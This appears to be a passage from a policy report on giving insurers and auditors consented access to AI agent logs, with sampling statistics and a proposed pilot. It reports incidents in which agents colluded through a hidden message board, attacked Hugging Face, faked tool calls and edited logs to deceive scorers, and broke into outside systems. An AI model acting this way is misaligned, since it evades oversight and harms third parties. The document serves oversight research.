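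Very long sessions need separate treatment. One with 1,400 tool calls would be about 700,000 tokens long and cost $3.50 just to read. Dubois and colleagues note that judges often overlook details in the middle of long texts, and suggest splitting such sessions into parts. Tang and colleagues instead cut each of the agent's turns to at most 5,000 characters, and to as few as 500 in very long sessions, keeping the beginning and end. This worked for a study of complaints because they kept the users' messages whole. In a check for false statements, it could easily delete evidence such as the one line showing that a ticket is non-refundable.

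Searching for the behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would cost $40,000 for the model judge and another $75,000 to check 5,000 false alarms by hand, and the judge might still miss the one real case. Narrowing the search with simple rules first would be cheaper. If the behaviour can only happen when an agent moves money, and 2% of sessions involve a payment, the judge has to read only 2,000 sessions. That costs $800 and produces about 100 false alarms. But if the rule leaves out a harmful session, the judge will never review it.

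## Judging whether the access amounts to oversight

Log access amounts to oversight if the reader sees enough of the right sessions and can act on a fault, and if news of the fault reaches people who aren't party to the reader's contract. A model judge can find a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions only if somebody shares a session that contains it. An insurer that read a million logs and adjusted its prices without disclosing the faults it found would be managing its own risk without making other companies' customers safer.

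### How many sessions are enough

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance that at least one of n independent sessions contains it is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by p.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1.9% of sessions, the rate at which Transluce found severe weakening of review in SWE-chat | About 160 |
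| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

Suppose a travel assistant handles 10 million sessions a year and users share 2% of them. The reader gets 200,000 sessions and has an 86% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions. With a judge that catches 90% of cases, the chance of flagging at least one is 83%.

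The chance of finding a problem depends on how many sessions outsiders can read, not on the share of users who opt in. A popular product can therefore supply enough logs even with a 2% opt-in share, but a specialist product with 50,000 sessions a year can't, even if every user agrees.

These figures assume that each session is independent of the others, but one user's sessions tend to resemble each other because the user has the same settings, habits and kind of work. If each user contributes m sessions and the correlation between sessions from the same user is ρ, then

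equivalent independent sessions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the 200,000 sessions let the reader estimate a rate about as precisely as 34,000 independent sessions would. The chance of seeing the rare behaviour at all could drop to 29% if cases come in groups of about six from the same user, or stay as high as 84% if most cases are isolated and a very few users have dozens. The reader seldom knows in advance which pattern is closer to the truth.

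Recruiting more users is therefore better than collecting more sessions from each. Ten sessions from each of 20,000 users provide as much information as about 105,000 independent sessions, three times as much as 50 sessions from each of 4,000 users. These figures assume a correlation of 0.1 between sessions from the same user, which may be too low for some behaviours, since one user supplied almost half of Transluce's severe cases of weakened review.

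### Whether they are the right sessions

Suppose users share 5% of all sessions, and 1.9% of those contain severe misconduct. The rate over all sessions, R, must lie within these bounds:

share × rate ≤ R ≤ share × rate + (1 − share)

If none of the unshared sessions contains severe misconduct, R is 0.05 × 1.9%, or 0.095%. If all of them do, R is 95.1%. Neither extreme is believable, but the shared logs can't rule out either. The width of the range depends only on the fraction of sessions that remain unshared.

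The reader can narrow the range by assuming something about how shared and unshared sessions differ. In the car insurance study, the volunteers' claims understated the rate for all customers by about a quarter, and an error of that size would put R at about 2.5%. If unshared sessions are at most five times as likely to contain severe misconduct as shared ones, R is at most 9.1%. But someone has to justify the factor of five, and a developer and its critics would probably choose different numbers.

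Random invitations provide better evidence. An insurer could pick users at random and offer half of them €5 and the other half €50 to share their logs. Suppose 20% accept the small reward and 60% the large one, and the severe rates are 1.9% and 3.1%. If everyone who would accept €5 would also accept €50, the rate among users who join only for the larger reward is

(0.6 × 3.1% − 0.2 × 1.9%) / 0.4 = 3.7%

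The insurer would learn that reluctant users have worse sessions, so its cheaper sample made sessions look better than they are. It still wouldn't know how sessions went for the 40% who refused €50. Without further assumptions, R could be anywhere from 1.9% to 41.9%, which is a large improvement on 95.1% but not a precise estimate.

Comparing the metadata of shared sessions with that of all sessions can help correct for users who refuse to share. Suppose 10% of shared sessions involve a payment, compared with 20% of all sessions. If severe misconduct occurs in 10% of the shared sessions with payments and 1% of the others, the shared average is 1.9%. Adjusting for the true mix of sessions raises it to 2.8%. This works only if the payment sessions users share resemble those they withhold. It also requires totals for all sessions, which usually come from the developer, although an employer can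 count sessions at its own gateway.

### Sessions that no user will share

Someone who uses an agent to commit fraud won't let an insurer read the logs. If no such users opt in, outside readers will see none of their sessions, whether 2% or 60% of all users opt in. Requiring log access for insurance affects only people who want insurance, and a criminal can run a downloaded model instead. The developer's monitoring and the records of the services under attack are much better sources of evidence about this kind of harm.

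Customers' consent also gives no access to the logs of agents that work inside the developer's own company, because there the developer is both the user and the deployer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from Anthropic's own use. If that is right, customers' consent leaves out the sessions where such harm is more likely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only because the four companies agreed to take part.

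#### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one particular flaw. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on 8 July some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

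No customer was involved, so none could have shared these logs. OpenAI instead let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They read about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

The transcripts included the agents' original reasoning, which users of OpenAI's products don't get. From it, METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They knew the attack was outside their task. They also thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. At least 96 transcripts contain faked tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

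All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. Some agents realised they could edit the log files on their own machines, and correctly concluded that the real record was elsewhere. An insurer that relies on a transcript from the user's laptop may have only the copy that an agent can edit.

#### Who controlled METR's access

| Decision | Who made it |
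|---|---|
| Period to investigate | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, one of them at OpenAI's request |
| Transcripts | OpenAI selected them, and METR could ask for more |
| Questioning the main model involved | OpenAI had withdrawn it, so METR couldn't |
| Quoting the agents' reasoning | OpenAI allowed 30 original excerpts, and METR had to paraphrase the rest |
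| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and METR could say whether anything important was missing |

OpenAI's first selection was too narrow. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor with two records of any agent's work could run the same check.

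Under the agreement, METR also couldn't examine OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, similar message boards that agents had used since May, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The public learned about some of this from OpenAI's report. According to *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026), some models deleted or altered records of their actions, and agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

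METR has called for investigations that would trace such behaviour back to training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days. METR therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no case of the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

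METR took no payment and stands by its findings. But it said that, while drafting, it was aware that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions. An investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have had to consider that risk.

#### Evidence withheld from the public

In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The researchers read only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but did neither.

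Jurkovic and colleagues thought the rating was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

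There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The same update announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Better access hasn't let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Ana's insurer sees far less than METR does, but Ana can show the log of her booking to anyone, and the developer has no right to edit what that person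 writes about it.

### Whether the reader can act

The agents set up their message board on the evening of 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by the afternoon of 11 July. A reader who received logs once a month would have learned about the attack weeks later. To stop it, the reader would have needed live access and the authority to interrupt the agents.

Only the developer can repair a faulty model, but an insurer can refuse cover and an auditor can withhold the next certificate until the developer does so.

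The reader then needs to check that the repair worked. If an agent misstated refund terms in 2% of bookings, about 150 repeat bookings without an error would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below 2%. The reader can't check this on real sessions if the grant ends as soon as the insurer reports the fault, so the grant should allow for a follow-up sample.

### Getting findings beyond the contract

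Insurers that pool their findings may discover that a fault each would have treated as a one-off is part of a pattern. Two similar cases are much harder to dismiss as a user's mistake than one. Suppose five insurers each read 40,000 sessions of the same product, and a fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If the sessions are independent, each insurer has a 33% chance of seeing the fault at least once but only a 6% chance of seeing it at least twice. Pooling their findings raises the chance of finding at least two cases to 59%.

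Insurers could pool their claims data, as medical insurers did for anaesthesia, but claims alone would leave out near misses and people who never complain. A shared record should also include faults that readers found in logs when nobody had filed a claim. Each entry would need the product and model version, the tools involved, what went wrong, how the reader confirmed it, and how many sessions the reader examined. It wouldn't need Ana's name or any of her text. A hash of the session identifier would show when two insurers had reported the same session.

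#### What a public registry can and can't show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) already collects public reports. It started with 602 candidates from sources such as security advisories, court records and the press, and merging duplicates left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Of these, 184 involve real harm, such as the deletion of the Replit user's database. The registry separates them from demonstrations such as EchoLeak, where nobody documented harm to a customer.

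That 38% isn't a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues stress that nobody knows the total number of sessions from which the reports came, and that the numbers depend on who publishes. One security researcher's website is the largest single source for the main group they analyse. NASA's voluntary system for reporting aviation safety problems has the same limitation, and NASA also warns against using its reports to estimate how often problems occur. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

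Full logs could fill some of the gaps. The public sources don't show what happened to the safeguards in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all of them. Ezell and colleagues attribute gaps of this kind to voluntary reporting, which usually leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. A reader with full logs could also use the number of sessions it had examined to estimate at least a rough rate.

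The registry also gives reason to look for failures that involve no attacker. It has 92 records of such failures, and 87 of them caused real harm. InjecAgent, a widely known security test for agents, leaves these failures out, since all 1,054 of its cases involve an attacker. Ordinary users' logs are a natural place to find them.

#### Confidentiality clauses

Ordinary commercial terms could together keep every confirmed fault out of a shared database. A developer may require an auditor to keep everything confidential in return for access. A settlement may pay the customer to stay silent, and an insurer may treat its analysis as a trade secret. The employer's lawyers may want the investigation under legal privilege.

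The remedy is an exception that the parties agree on before anyone has found anything:

> The reader may report any confirmed agent fault to a shared registry. The report may name the product and describe the fault, but may not include personal data, source code or the text of prompts. The developer has ten working days to identify trade secrets or an unrepaired security hole. It may ask for the removal of a trade secret and may delay publication of a security hole for up to 90 days. It may not otherwise prevent the report. No settlement may limit this right.

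A developer would still know about the fault before the public did, which is reasonable if criminals could exploit it. The insurer may be harder to persuade, since it would be giving competitors information it paid to collect. It would get something in return if only contributors could search the detailed records, and everyone else could still read short public summaries.

### Comparison with mandatory access

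| | Consent-based access | Mandatory incident reporting | Regulator's access to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Users who agree, and none of the developer's internal agents | Every company the law names, but only incidents that it notices | Potentially every session, including internal ones |
| Independence | High if the log comes from the user or an outside record | Low, because the company writes the report | High from the developer, but exposed to political pressure |
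| Speed | Immediate for a laptop agent, slow if the developer resists | A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident | Fast with standing access, slow if the company goes to court |
| Cost | A few dollars or less per session for coding agents | Low for the public | High, as the stock market's central audit trail shows |

Mandatory reporting is weak because a company can report only what it has found. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and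 found no other case as serious.

No consent scheme will cover anywhere near 481 million transcripts, but having to prepare the files for an outsider exposed an omission that Anthropic's own search had missed. The count of three would have satisfied a law that required only a report.

A government can also produce its own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported this itself. Governments can run such tests before a model is released, but the tests don't show how often something similar happens to people like Ana.

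Regulators' access is clearly the better tool for overseeing dangerous behaviour inside developers, and consent can't replace it. Consented logs are more useful for checking whether mandatory reports are complete. Suppose a developer reports 70 serious incidents in a year. Outside readers independently find 12 in users' logs, and the developer had reported only seven of them. The developer seems to report about 58% of incidents, which would put the true total at about 120.

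With only 12 cases, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 250. The method also assumes that incidents in users' logs are as likely as others to appear in the developer's reports. Kumar and colleagues warn that we can't work out how many incidents went unreported from the overlaps between their public sources, because those sources weren't random samples. Logs from randomly invited users would be a better basis for the estimate.

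### A pilot

A one-year pilot with one coding agent and one travel assistant could test all this. A university or non-profit should run it, with an insurer and an auditor reading the logs.

1. Before it starts, each developer makes a list of the serious faults it already knows about and deposits a hash of the list. It opens the list at the end, and the hash proves that it added nothing in the meantime.
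2. An outside statistician draws 20,000 users at random from the two products. Half are offered $10 to take part and half $50.
3. Each participant signs a grant like Ana's. Software picks ten of their sessions at random, and the participant may withhold any of them. The readers see how many.
4. The readers request the logs from whoever holds them, and compare a sample with bank, booking or code-hosting records.
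5. The organisers secretly add 100 sessions with known faults. A model judge reads everything, a second model challenges its flags, and people check the rest.
6. The readers report confirmed faults to the users, the developers and a shared registry.

If 20% accept the smaller reward and 50% the larger, the pilot will have 7,000 users and up to 70,000 sessions. If sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, 70,000 sessions are equivalent to about 37,000 independent ones. The readers will then probably see any fault that occurs more than once in about 12,000 sessions. They could also detect a difference of about half a percentage point in severe faults between the two reward groups.

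The rewards would cost $270,000. At the prices in the earlier example, reading and labelling would add about $106,000. The total, before the organisers' salaries, would be slightly less than the value of the credits METR used in six days at OpenAI.

The organisers should publish the standards for success in advance. The thresholds below are judgements, and others could reasonably set them higher or lower.

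| Question | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Do enough users agree? | At least 40% accept $50 | Fewer than 15% accept $50 |
| Are the sessions representative? | Severe rates in the two reward groups differ by less than a quarter | Users who join only for $50 have at least three times the severe rate of the others |
| Do usable logs arrive? | 90% arrive within ten working days, with tool results | Fewer than half do |
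| Do the readers catch faults? | They find at least 80 of the 100 added sessions | They find fewer than 50 |
| Do they learn anything new? | At least three serious faults are missing from the developers' lists | None is missing |
| Does anyone act? | Developers repair most confirmed faults within 60 days, and repeat runs confirm it | Most remain after six months |
| Do findings travel? | An insurer or employer outside the pilot changes a policy or setting because of one | No one outside the pilot uses them |
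| Does privacy hold? | Independent testers can't identify bystanders from what the readers saw | The testers identify bystanders, or a reader leaks a log |

Good results on some questions shouldn't offset a poor result on another. If users agree but the logs don't arrive, the remedy is a legal right to the logs, and higher rewards would waste money. If the logs arrive and the readers catch the added faults but find nothing the developers didn't already know, the developers' own monitoring is working well for these products, and Ana has little reason to give up her privacy.
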